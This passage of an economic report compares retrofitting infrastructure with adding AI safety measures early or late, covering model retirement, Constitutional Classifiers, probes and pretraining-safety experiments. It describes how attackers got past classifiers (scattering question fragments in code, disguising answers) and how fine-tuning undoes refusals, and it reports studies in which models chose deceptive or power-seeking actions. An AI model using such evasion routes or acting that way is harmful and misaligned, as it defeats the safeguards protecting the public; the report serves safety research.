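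The argument also assumes that every sector will have to be converted eventually and that planners know which equipment to buy. These assumptions set both p and q to 1 in the decision rule. A planner who is unsure of either assumption has a reason to go more slowly.

### How the option to retrofit affects the first design

Framstad and Strand studied that uncertainty. In their model, a builder decides how much energy a new piece of infrastructure will use, and a lower-energy design costs more to build. The damage from each ton of emissions rises over time but fluctuates unpredictably. At any later date, the owner can pay for one retrofit that removes all the emissions.

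As in Pindyck's pollution example, more uncertainty makes the owner wait longer. The owner retrofits only when damage reaches a level that is higher than it would be under certainty. With a discount rate of 5 percent and damage growing by 2 percent a year on average, their formula gives these results:

| Typical yearly fluctuation in damage | Damage level that justifies a retrofit (certainty = 100) |
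|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 120 |
| 20% | 163 |

If damage grows 2 percent a year, it takes about nine years to rise from 100 to 120, so even the smaller fluctuation can delay a retrofit by about that long.

The option to retrofit also changes the original design. Because the owner can avoid the worst outcomes by retrofitting later, the builder gives more weight to the good outcomes, which makes a cheaper, dirtier design look better. Framstad and Strand prove this when retrofit costs are proportional to the emissions removed, and in some other cases. Emissions then increase because the infrastructure is dirtier and stays that way for longer.

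*Infrastructure investments under uncertainty with the possibility of retrofit*, a simulation study, found that the option to retrofit can significantly reduce both expected energy use and total costs, even though it leads to dirtier first designs that cancel part of the benefit.

In Framstad and Strand's model, building dirty and retrofitting late is efficient if the builder pays the full cost of the emissions. Most builders pay less than that, so they choose designs that are too dirty and retrofit too late, and uncertainty can make both problems worse. The model assumes a retrofit costs the same whenever it happens. Framstad and Strand note that the conclusion is less reassuring for something like a city's layout, where a retrofit may be impossible or extremely expensive.

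This assumption largely explains why the two models lead to such different advice. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues assume that the work will certainly be needed and that rushing it is expensive, while Framstad and Strand assume that it might not be needed and that its price will never rise. An owner who expects the price to rise quickly has much less to gain from waiting.

### Grandfathering

Laws can produce lock-in even when the technology doesn't. One way is grandfathering, which exempts existing structures and products from a rule that applies to new ones. For example, the 1994 ship-collision requirement exempted older bridges.

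There are good reasons to exempt existing structures from new safety rules. Retrofitting usually costs more than building a measure in, so the same rule can be worthwhile for new structures and wasteful for old ones. Owners who followed the rules of their time may also reasonably object to paying twice. But politics also favors exemptions, because the owners of existing structures know what a new rule would cost them and can organize against it, while many of the people who will build later don't yet know that they will.

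An exemption can also keep old structures in use longer. Suppose an old power plant costs $50 million a year to run, and a cleaner replacement would cost $48 million a year, including construction. The owner would replace the old plant. But if a new rule meant to reduce pollution adds $5 million a year to the cost of the replacement and exempts the old plant, the replacement would cost $53 million a year, and the owner would keep the dirtier plant open longer.

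The exemption often ends if the owner substantially modifies the structure. Since the 1970s, for example, American air-pollution law has applied strict standards to new power plants and to old ones whose owners modify them. Owners may therefore avoid useful upgrades to keep from triggering the stricter rule.

Lawmakers can limit these effects by giving the exemption an end date. Owners then know when they will have to pay for the measure, which restores some of the incentive to build it in at the start. Lawmakers can also end the exemption when other work already makes access cheap, as in the proposal to require wiring for electric cars when California owners repave their parking lots.

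### Telling lock-in from an ordinary switching cost

A growing number of people or things that depend on the original choice is a better sign of lock-in than a high price alone, because almost any change to a finished structure costs money. Each new typist who learned QWERTY made the layout harder to replace, and the same can happen when companies build products around one AI model. By contrast, about as many people or things depend on a noise wall after 30 years as when it was new.

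An early choice is also harder to change when there is no natural date for replacing what was built. A culvert eventually needs replacing, but a railway's track and trains never all need replacing at the same time, so there is no such date for changing the gauge.

| Early choice | Do more things come to depend on it? | Does switching get harder? | Is there a natural replacement date? |
|---|---|---|---|
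| Road without a noise wall | Few | Little | Not needed, since a wall can be added beside the road |
| Plain culvert under a quiet road | Few | Little | Yes, when the pipe wears out |
| City built around highways | Yes, as housing spreads | Yes | No, because the layout outlasts each road |
| Railway gauge | Yes, as lines connect | Yes | No |
| Keyboard layout | Yes, as people learn it | Yes | No |
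| Reactor type | Yes, as suppliers and utilities gain experience | Yes | For each plant, but not for the type |

The rate at which the retrofit multiple rises is the most useful number to watch. Suppose a retrofit that is certain to be necessary costs four times as much as the designed-in measure would have, and the owner discounts at 5 percent a year. If the multiple rises by 2 percent a year after inflation, it reaches about 4.9 in ten years, which is worth 3.0 today, so waiting is cheaper, apart from any harm in the meantime. If the multiple rises by 8 percent a year, it reaches about 8.6, which is worth 5.3 today. The cost is then rising faster than the discount rate, so an owner who will have to retrofit eventually should do it now, even if waiting would do no harm.

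## How far an AI model resembles a highway

A large AI model has several of the features that make highways expensive to change. The developer pays most of the training cost before anyone uses the model, and can't easily split it into small installments. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute model described earlier, pretraining took about 44 of the 56 training days. If the team later wanted different pretraining data, it would have to repeat that stage and everything after it.

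Changing one property of a model by itself is also hard. Training adjusts billions of parameters together, and a trait such as a tendency to flatter people usually depends on many of them. Further training can weaken the trait, but it may change other behavior too.

Customers then build products on the model. The automation company Make, for example, warned its customers that any workflow using Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after June 15, 2026 (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Moving to a newer model can also take work. Some requests written for Claude Opus 5 produced errors on Opus 5.5, which came out two months later, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

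The cost of switching models looks modest, though. The same article describes an Anthropic employee's demonstration in which a prompt written for Opus 4.8 cost 2.45 cents per customer ticket. Running it unchanged on Opus 5.5 cost 2.02 cents, and rewriting it for the new model reduced this to 1.83 cents. Unlike changing a railway's gauge, switching saved the customer money even before any rewriting.

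People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, users campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign was a sign of this problem. If the critic is right, a safety flaw helped create the dependence that made the model harder to withdraw.

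### How quickly labs replace their models

AI models differ from highways most in how often they are replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model about every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to a chart that 新智元 describes.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest possible retirement dates for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that are exactly one year after their release. If the same is true of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic released these five Opus models between February and September 2026, with 42 to 70 days between consecutive releases.

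Old models stay available for longer than that. The table combines Anthropic's dates with OpenAI's list of shutdowns.

| Model | Date of version | End of normal access | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

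Products can drop a model before its developer retires it. GitHub (2026) scheduled Opus 4.6 for removal from its Copilot coding assistant on September 1, about seven months after the model's release, while Anthropic plans to offer the model until at least February 2027.

Most customers leave a model before it is shut down. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models. Its data come from Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. These developers may switch more readily than other customers.

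If the half-life is the time a model takes to lose half its traffic, the harm from a flaw fades even when nobody fixes it:

*total remaining harm = current weekly harm × half-life in weeks ÷ 0.693*

Suppose a flaw in a model does $1 million of harm a week, and the model's use halves every six weeks. The remaining harm totals about $8.7 million, so a retrofit to that model alone is worth at most that much. But if every successor inherits the flaw and total use stays constant, the harm continues at $52 million a year.

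A model's successor can inherit its flaws because labs often build several models on one pretrained base. The Olmo team made two variants from the same base, and OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3. The companies' lists of release dates don't show which recent models share a base, so labs may replace bases much less often than they release models. Still, even a new base may take only months. 新智元 reports that Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026 and that by September outside observers widely expected its release around the end of the year.

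Early safety measures become more attractive as more models share a base. Suppose a measure costs $4 million in pretraining or $1.5 million for each model in post-training, and protects equally well either way. Adding it in post-training costs $3 million for two models, which is less than in pretraining, but $6 million for four, which is more. A lab therefore needs to estimate how many models it will build on a base to compare the two costs.

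### Fixing every copy at once

Washington's highway agency has to dig at each blocked stream to fix the culvert there. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can change a shared filter once, and every later request will pass through the new version. The fix may be expensive to develop, but copying it costs almost nothing.

Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. Someone who finds a way around the model's safeguards may be able to use it against every copy until the lab responds, whereas highway culverts usually fail one at a time.

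A lab can withdraw a model on a few months' notice, but a highway agency can't close every road of a certain design that quickly. Customers' dependence on a model limits how fast a lab can withdraw it, but not by much. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, but may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. When a base model shuts down, the versions that customers have fine-tuned shut down with it.

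### Which safety measures are embedded?

How closely a safety measure resembles a culvert depends on where it sits in the system.

| Safety measure | Type | What it takes to change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pretraining data | Embedded | Pretraining again, or waiting for the next base model |
| Architecture, the basic design of the model's computations | Embedded | The same, and often new software to run the model |
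| Post-training for safe behavior | Partly embedded | More training, then new tests, for every variant |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | Mostly separable | Training a small detector for each model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separable | Updating a separate program |
| Limits on who can use the model | Separable | Changing accounts and rules |

The formula for culverts, 1 + 1/*s*, gives a rough multiple for the first row. If better pretraining data would have added 1 percent, or $27,500, to Olmo 3's $2.75 million training bill, adding it after release would mean repeating the whole training sequence. That would cost about $2.78 million, or 101 times as much as using the better data from the start.

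The multiple is lower for a measure in post-training, which took 9 of the 56 days, or about 16 percent. If the measure again adds 1 percent to the total bill, repeating post-training with the measure included costs about 17 percent of that bill, or 17 times as much as including it the first time. This figure is rough because the day count leaves out the computing used to generate the training data, and because a short round of extra training might be enough.

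Few labs would retrain a released model just to add one safety measure. They would add it to the next model, where the extra cost is again 1 percent, the same as building it in early. A culvert's owner can also wait until the culvert is replaced, but that may take decades instead of months.

### How one safety filter became cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of a separable measure. They are programs designed to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving information it should refuse to give, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of rules about what is allowed, which it calls a constitution, generated artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

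The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in Anthropic's tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that it added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

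A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two kinds of attack that still worked. Some attackers split a dangerous question into pieces and scattered them through a long block of code. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings," so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

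The team first replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the request and the answer together. This made successful attacks rarer but increased computation by half. They then added a smaller classifier that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones, about 10 percent of the traffic, to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much computation as the larger one. If checking everything with the larger classifier takes 100 units of computation, the two-stage version takes about 33 + 10, or 43.

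Finally, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the numbers the model computes while writing its answer. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which reduces the computation from 43 to about 5.5, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving they report for this step.

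The third column below is an estimate that assumes the first system in the table added the same 23.7 percent as the original version.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of the model's own computing | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | About 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
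| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | About 7% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | About 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.8 percent estimate is close to Anthropic's own figure of about 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4. For a lab that spends $500 million a year running its models (an invented figure), the filter's yearly cost would fall from about $119 million to $5 million.

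The improvement in protection is less certain. The last system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but it had one in 198,000 queries and the second system had two in 226,000, which are too few to tell the two systems apart. The systems also protected different Claude models. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073 percent in the table.

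Under the decision rule, a falling price is a reason to wait. A lab that had waited a year for the more efficient filter would have saved a lot of computing, but its model would have gone without this protection for that year. There also might not have been a better filter to adopt, because Anthropic's team designed the new one after studying how attackers got past the old one. Similarly, a highway agency may have to build a few fish-passable culverts to find out which designs work.

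Some of the saving did not depend on that experience. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a first check that uses little compute to 2001 work on detecting objects in images. The cost of a retrofit can therefore fall quickly once engineers apply existing methods from another field.

The cheaper version, a probe, is slightly harder to separate from the model. An outside company can put an ordinary filter around someone else's model, but a probe needs access to the model's internal computations, and a lab has to train a new one for each model. A probe doesn't change the model's parameters, so a lab can still add it after training.

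### Is software a closer comparison?

Developers replace software often and copy it for almost nothing, as they do AI models. Software engineers also claim that fixing problems early is cheaper. In 1981, Barry Boehm published figures suggesting that a mistake in a program's requirements costs 5 times as much to fix during design as at the start, 10 times as much during coding and 50 times as much during testing. Another of his charts shows the cost rising a hundredfold before delivery on large projects.

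*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced most later citations of this effect back to Boehm's book and related work. Boehm's data came from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, and the data points are not public. In a small survey, software engineers still agreed with the effect more strongly than with any of the ten other rules they saw.

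Menzies and colleagues then tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. The table shows the median time to fix a defect.

| Where the defect entered | Fixed early | Fixed in later testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.8 |
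| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 |

Only the threefold increase for planning defects was statistically significant. In some other comparisons, late fixes took less time than early ones. Menzies and colleagues conclude that delay has no consistent effect, and suggest that better tools may have made late changes easier than they were in the 1970s.

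The study can't rule out that late fixes take much longer in rare cases. Of the requirements defects that lasted until system testing, one in ten took more than two hours to fix. Of those that developers caught at the first review, one in ten took more than 42 minutes. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but the times varied so much that a real effect would have been hard to detect. The projects were also short, with a median of 61 days, and all used the same management method, developed by the institute that employs two of the study's four authors.

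More importantly, the data stop before delivery. Fixing a defect during testing is like changing an AI model before its release, which counts as designing the safety measure in. A retrofit is like a repair after delivery, for which the evidence is poorer. Menzies and colleagues report estimates from workshop participants at Toshiba and IBM that fixing a defect after delivery in large projects costs 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early, but nobody can check the underlying data.

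The cost of changing software is probably a good guide to the cost of changing a model's filters, which are software. It is a worse guide to the cost of changing the model itself, because a programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually rewrite it, but nobody can do the same with a trait that depends on billions of parameters.

### What can outlast a model

Fast replacement helps only if the old version goes away. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error. Nobody can retire a model this way once its weights (parameters) are on other people's computers. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights publicly about a week later, and Meta had no way to recall every copy.

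Many developers now release weights on purpose. Models with downloadable weights handled 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, but only 14 percent of estimated spending went to them (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). A company that hosts such a model can replace a flawed version with a better one, but it can't replace private copies. Most users may still switch to the new version within months, but anyone with a copy of the flawed one can keep it indefinitely.

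When a developer releases a model's weights, the separable measures in the table above offer little protection, because anyone running a copy can leave out the filters. Any protection has to be in the weights before release and survive whatever further training users do. Release is irreversible, so the value of waiting described earlier also applies. A lab that keeps its weights private for another six months can still publish them afterwards.

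A change of architecture might also have lasting effects, but this is conjecture. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before answering, which lets people or other programs check it. A lab might switch to a better-performing design that reasons only in numbers, then build its software and training methods around it. As with a railway gauge, each addition would make it more expensive to switch back. But labs train new models often, which would give them regular chances to reverse the choice. Probes might still detect some kinds of harmful content, since they don't need the reasoning to be in words.

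The evidence is better that training pipelines (the code, data and routines a lab uses to make a model) outlast individual models. OpenAI's team, for example, prepared later models for release faster by reusing its code and data. Anthropic used its method of generating examples from a constitution to protect several generations of Claude. Reuse makes a good safety measure cheaper with each new model, but it could also pass a mistake in the shared data from one model to the next. Any estimate of how often this happens, or how expensive the mistakes are to remove, is conjecture.

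Data centers most closely resemble the other infrastructure in this report because they are buildings. A lab can hire more guards or add monitoring software at any time, but changing the room layout, cabling or chips could mean shutting down part of the site, much as strengthening a bridge disrupts traffic. The retrofit multiple for such changes seems likely to be well above 1, but this is also conjecture without early and late prices for the same site. If someone stole a model's weights before the lab fixed its security, the theft would matter more than the cost of the fix, because the lab could not recall the stolen copy.

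## Experiments on early and late safety training

Changing a finished model's pretraining data is so expensive that a lab has good reason to look for a cheaper measure later in training. Experiments can show whether the cheaper measure works as well. Researchers can train several copies of a small model that differ only in when a safety measure starts, whereas highway agencies can't run such an experiment with a road. Almost all the measures they have tested start before release, but some start much later in training than others.

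*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for starting safety training in pretraining. In its best method, a scoring program rated the text, and the model learned to predict text given its rating, so that a developer could later request highly rated text. This reduced undesirable output, such as offensive comments, up to tenfold. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, which the paper describes as learning bad behavior and then unlearning it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that rating the text takes little computing compared with pretraining. But the models had only about 100 million parameters, and the study did not test different starting points within pretraining.

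### Varying the start within pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the interventions began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, using interventions from *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Another AI model rewrote harmful passages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger. The most harmful passages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons. In some experiments, the team also inserted a special marker into harmful text as a warning.

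The interventions started at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or not at all. Until they started, the team trained the model only on text it had filtered for safety.

| Interventions start after | Tokens of filtered text first | Tokens with interventions in the mix | Average score on seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
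| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion | None | 36.1% |

Sam and colleagues tested how often each model complied with harmful requests at three stages: after pretraining, after training as an assistant, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data, like this mathematics, contains nothing harmful.

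They also produced answers in two ways. In ordinary decoding, the program picks each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops the half in which the warning marker is most likely to come next. SafeBeam uses the labels the model learned in pretraining to steer it away from harm.

Under ordinary decoding, the models whose interventions started after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were often the safest. The base model trained only on filtered text was the least safe. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the 20 percent start did best. With SafeBeam, a start at 0 percent was best at all three stages, probably because the model had more training in linking the marker with harmful text. When an algorithm searched for strings of characters that would break each model, however, SafeBeam was much more robust with a start at 20 or 60 percent,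 and timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding.

The poor result for filtered text alone agrees with *Safety Pretraining*, which found that training only on safe text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. Adding the rewritten unsafe text made the model less likely to comply.

Early interventions did not obviously reduce ability. The averages in the table differ by at most 1.6 percentage points, and about one point of that comes from a single trivia test. The order of the scores is also inconsistent, since the model with no interventions scored slightly higher than the one whose interventions started at 60 percent.

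All four models began with filtered text, though, and filtering is itself an early safety measure. The experiment therefore compares kinds of early protection. It doesn't show what happens when a lab ignores safety for the first 60 percent of pretraining and then tries to fix the model, which would be closer to replacing a plain culvert under a finished road.

The models also differed in how much protection they received. Sam and colleagues point out that the 0 percent start, which received the most, did not do best on every test, so more protection is not always safer. But an intermediate amount might be best, in which case quantity could explain part of the apparent effect of timing.

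### Repairing a model that began without protection

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to testing neglect followed by repair. They used an AI model to write short first-person comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, judging the preceding text by a written list of values. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining. They trained another on ordinary text, including harmful documents, and introduced the same comments only at the end, in midtraining. Every model then went through identical post-training.

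The early start did much better on tests of values. One test poses dilemmas that the training never covered. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The next table shows the early start's lead over the midtraining-only version at two scales.

| Model | Lead on the dilemmas | Lead on the hardest questions about the listed values |
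|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About 4 points | About 7 points |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 19 points | 14 points |

At the larger scale, the model that saw the comments early also scored 18 points higher than one that never saw them. The late repair therefore did not improve the score on the dilemmas, and may have lowered it by about a point. Midtraining alone, however, made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as an early start did, so a lab that cared only about jailbreaks could have waited.

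The late version achieved less in this experiment and used about 21 times as much extra computing, measured in tokens. To show both models the same comments in the same context, the team had to run about 55 billion tokens of documents through the late model a second time. The early model needed only the comments themselves, about 2.7 billion tokens. A lab that didn't need such an exact comparison could avoid most of the difference by holding some documents back and attaching the comments to those. Neither figure includes the computing needed to write the comments.

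Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) got a result more favorable to late measures in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model behaves badly partly because it was trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. For some models, about 1 percent of the text was invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems. In one set, the AI turned down a tempting chance to deceive people or gain power, and in the other it took the chance.

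The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and two possible actions.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Giving both models the same post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

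Tice and colleagues then tried adding the documents late. They took a base model that had finished midtraining without the documents and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout. Both rates were measured under the same conditions, which differ from those for the 9 percent figure. The late version was trained on only about a tenth as many of the documents.

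We can estimate the extra compute each approach needed from the paper's figures. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip. Including the documents throughout training added about 1 percent to the training text, or 200 chip-hours. The late version added a billion tokens, or about 36 chip-hours at the same compute per token. It therefore used less than a fifth as much extra compute for almost the same result.

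If the lab had already completed post-training, it would have to repeat that too. Repeating the first part, which used about 4 billion tokens, would bring the late version's total to about 180 chip-hours, not counting a further stage of training on comparisons between better and worse answers. The late version would then use roughly as much computing as the early one. Post-training takes a much larger share of the computing in a frontier model, so repeating it could easily make the late version use more than the early one.

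The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 percent to 45 percent with early documents and to 47 percent with late ones. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so they don't know how much of these differences is due to chance.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Minder and colleagues, who tested models on dilemmas further from the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents about situations similar to many of their test questions, although the improvement also appeared on questions from a textbook they hadn't used for the documents. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI should behave in familiar situations but less effective at changing what it does in unfamiliar ones.

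### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower protection. They tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, using less dangerous topics as a stand-in. A keyword search picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. A small classifier could then check those documents and put the harmless ones back. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different versions of this filter.

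The filter worked without an obvious loss of general ability. On biology questions where the model had to judge each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the model with the strictest filter scored 24 percent, about the same as guessing. The strictest-filter model's average on tests of general knowledge and reasoning was only half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model's, and some of the other filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one.

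O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing the knowledge after training with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous text. This worked about as well as filtering at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no dangerous biology in it, was enough to undo it. The same fine-tuning didn't affect the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier methods of protecting a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

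That durability matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it is still limited. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which a determined attacker could easily afford. Good data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team put a relevant passage in the request, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage. The two measures therefore work well together, although no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

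O'Brien and colleagues give the clearest figure in this research, estimating that the two-step filter added 0.83 percent to the computing needed for training, including what was needed to build the filter. The formula used for culverts then gives a retrofit multiple of about 121 for adding the same filter after release.

The 0.83 percent includes only the arithmetic done on specialized chips. The whole filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. That is about 14 percent of the chip time Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size, although many of the chips may have been idle while ordinary processors searched for keywords. If the lab had to pay for all 2,900 hours, the multiple would fall to about 8.

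Filtering worked for biology, even though training on safe text alone made models less safe in other experiments. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn knowledge and tendencies differently. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning the fact. A tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may even need to have read about harmful behavior to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples of AI behavior worked better than removing bad ones.

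### Later training can undo earlier training

Safety training that comes last can be fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can make an aligned model comply with harmful requests, and that models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that behavior learned in pretraining is harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. If so, safety measures in pretraining should last longer, but several experiments in 2026 found that the effects of midtraining, which also comes before post-training, can wear off quickly.

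Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which is a set of rules for sharing the work fairly. The team trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AIs that follow the charter or AIs that maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example assignments.

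In the basic version, the fairest crew was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fit both motives. The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The table shows how often the largest model then acted on its midtrained motive when the two motives conflicted.

| Fine-tuning examples | Model midtrained on the charter | Model midtrained on profit |
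|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favor the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

A few tens of thousands of fine-tuning tokens outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. More midtraining didn't solve the problem. Across three models and up to a billion tokens, changing the fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than changing the amount of midtraining.

However, the 2 percent matters more than its size suggests, because the other 98 percent of the examples gave the model no information about which motive to follow. All the examples that did distinguish between the motives favored the same one. In a real training set, some would probably support the intended motive. Baines and colleagues tried such a mixture, with 10 percent of the examples favoring each motive, and found that midtraining still had less influence than before.

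They also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning left out. After fine-tuning on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model without charter midtraining. In a smaller model, midtraining raised the rate only from 26 to 37 percent. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models became less likely to use the rules missing from fine-tuning as fine-tuning went on.

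After the conflicting examples, the charter-trained model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, but it usually chose the cheapest crew. A lab that tested the model only by asking about its values would have concluded that the early training had lasted.

Later training can erase the effects of earlier training even when the two are unrelated. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of general instruction training unrelated to animals. The comparison was unequal because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant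 tokens as the answers, but this doesn't affect the finding that the advantage faded.

The effects of Minder and colleagues' early training were more durable, but they did not fully last. After the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse on the tests of values, but those trained on the comments throughout pretraining still did better than the rest. Resistance to jailbreaks did not last in any of the models. On one set of harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent.

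The team repaired most of the damage by mixing only 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training. The success rate returned to about 2 percent, and the scores on values largely recovered. Early training was still useful, but keeping its benefit required some maintenance, much as a stormwater basin has to be cleaned out no matter when it was built.

The benefit also depended on later choices. Minder and colleagues' early training improved the answers to the dilemmas only when the post-training examples had a similar style and expressed the same values. With ordinary examples, most of the advantage disappeared. This lowers *q* in the decision rule, the chance that an early measure is the right one, because a lab choosing its pretraining data may not yet know what its post-training will look like.

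### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these studies used much simpler post-training than a frontier lab does, and Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 follow-up that did. The team took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained two copies of it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the other on documents about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. The team then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train all three to solve mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

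On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AI and the copy trained on text about bad AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example writing code for tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

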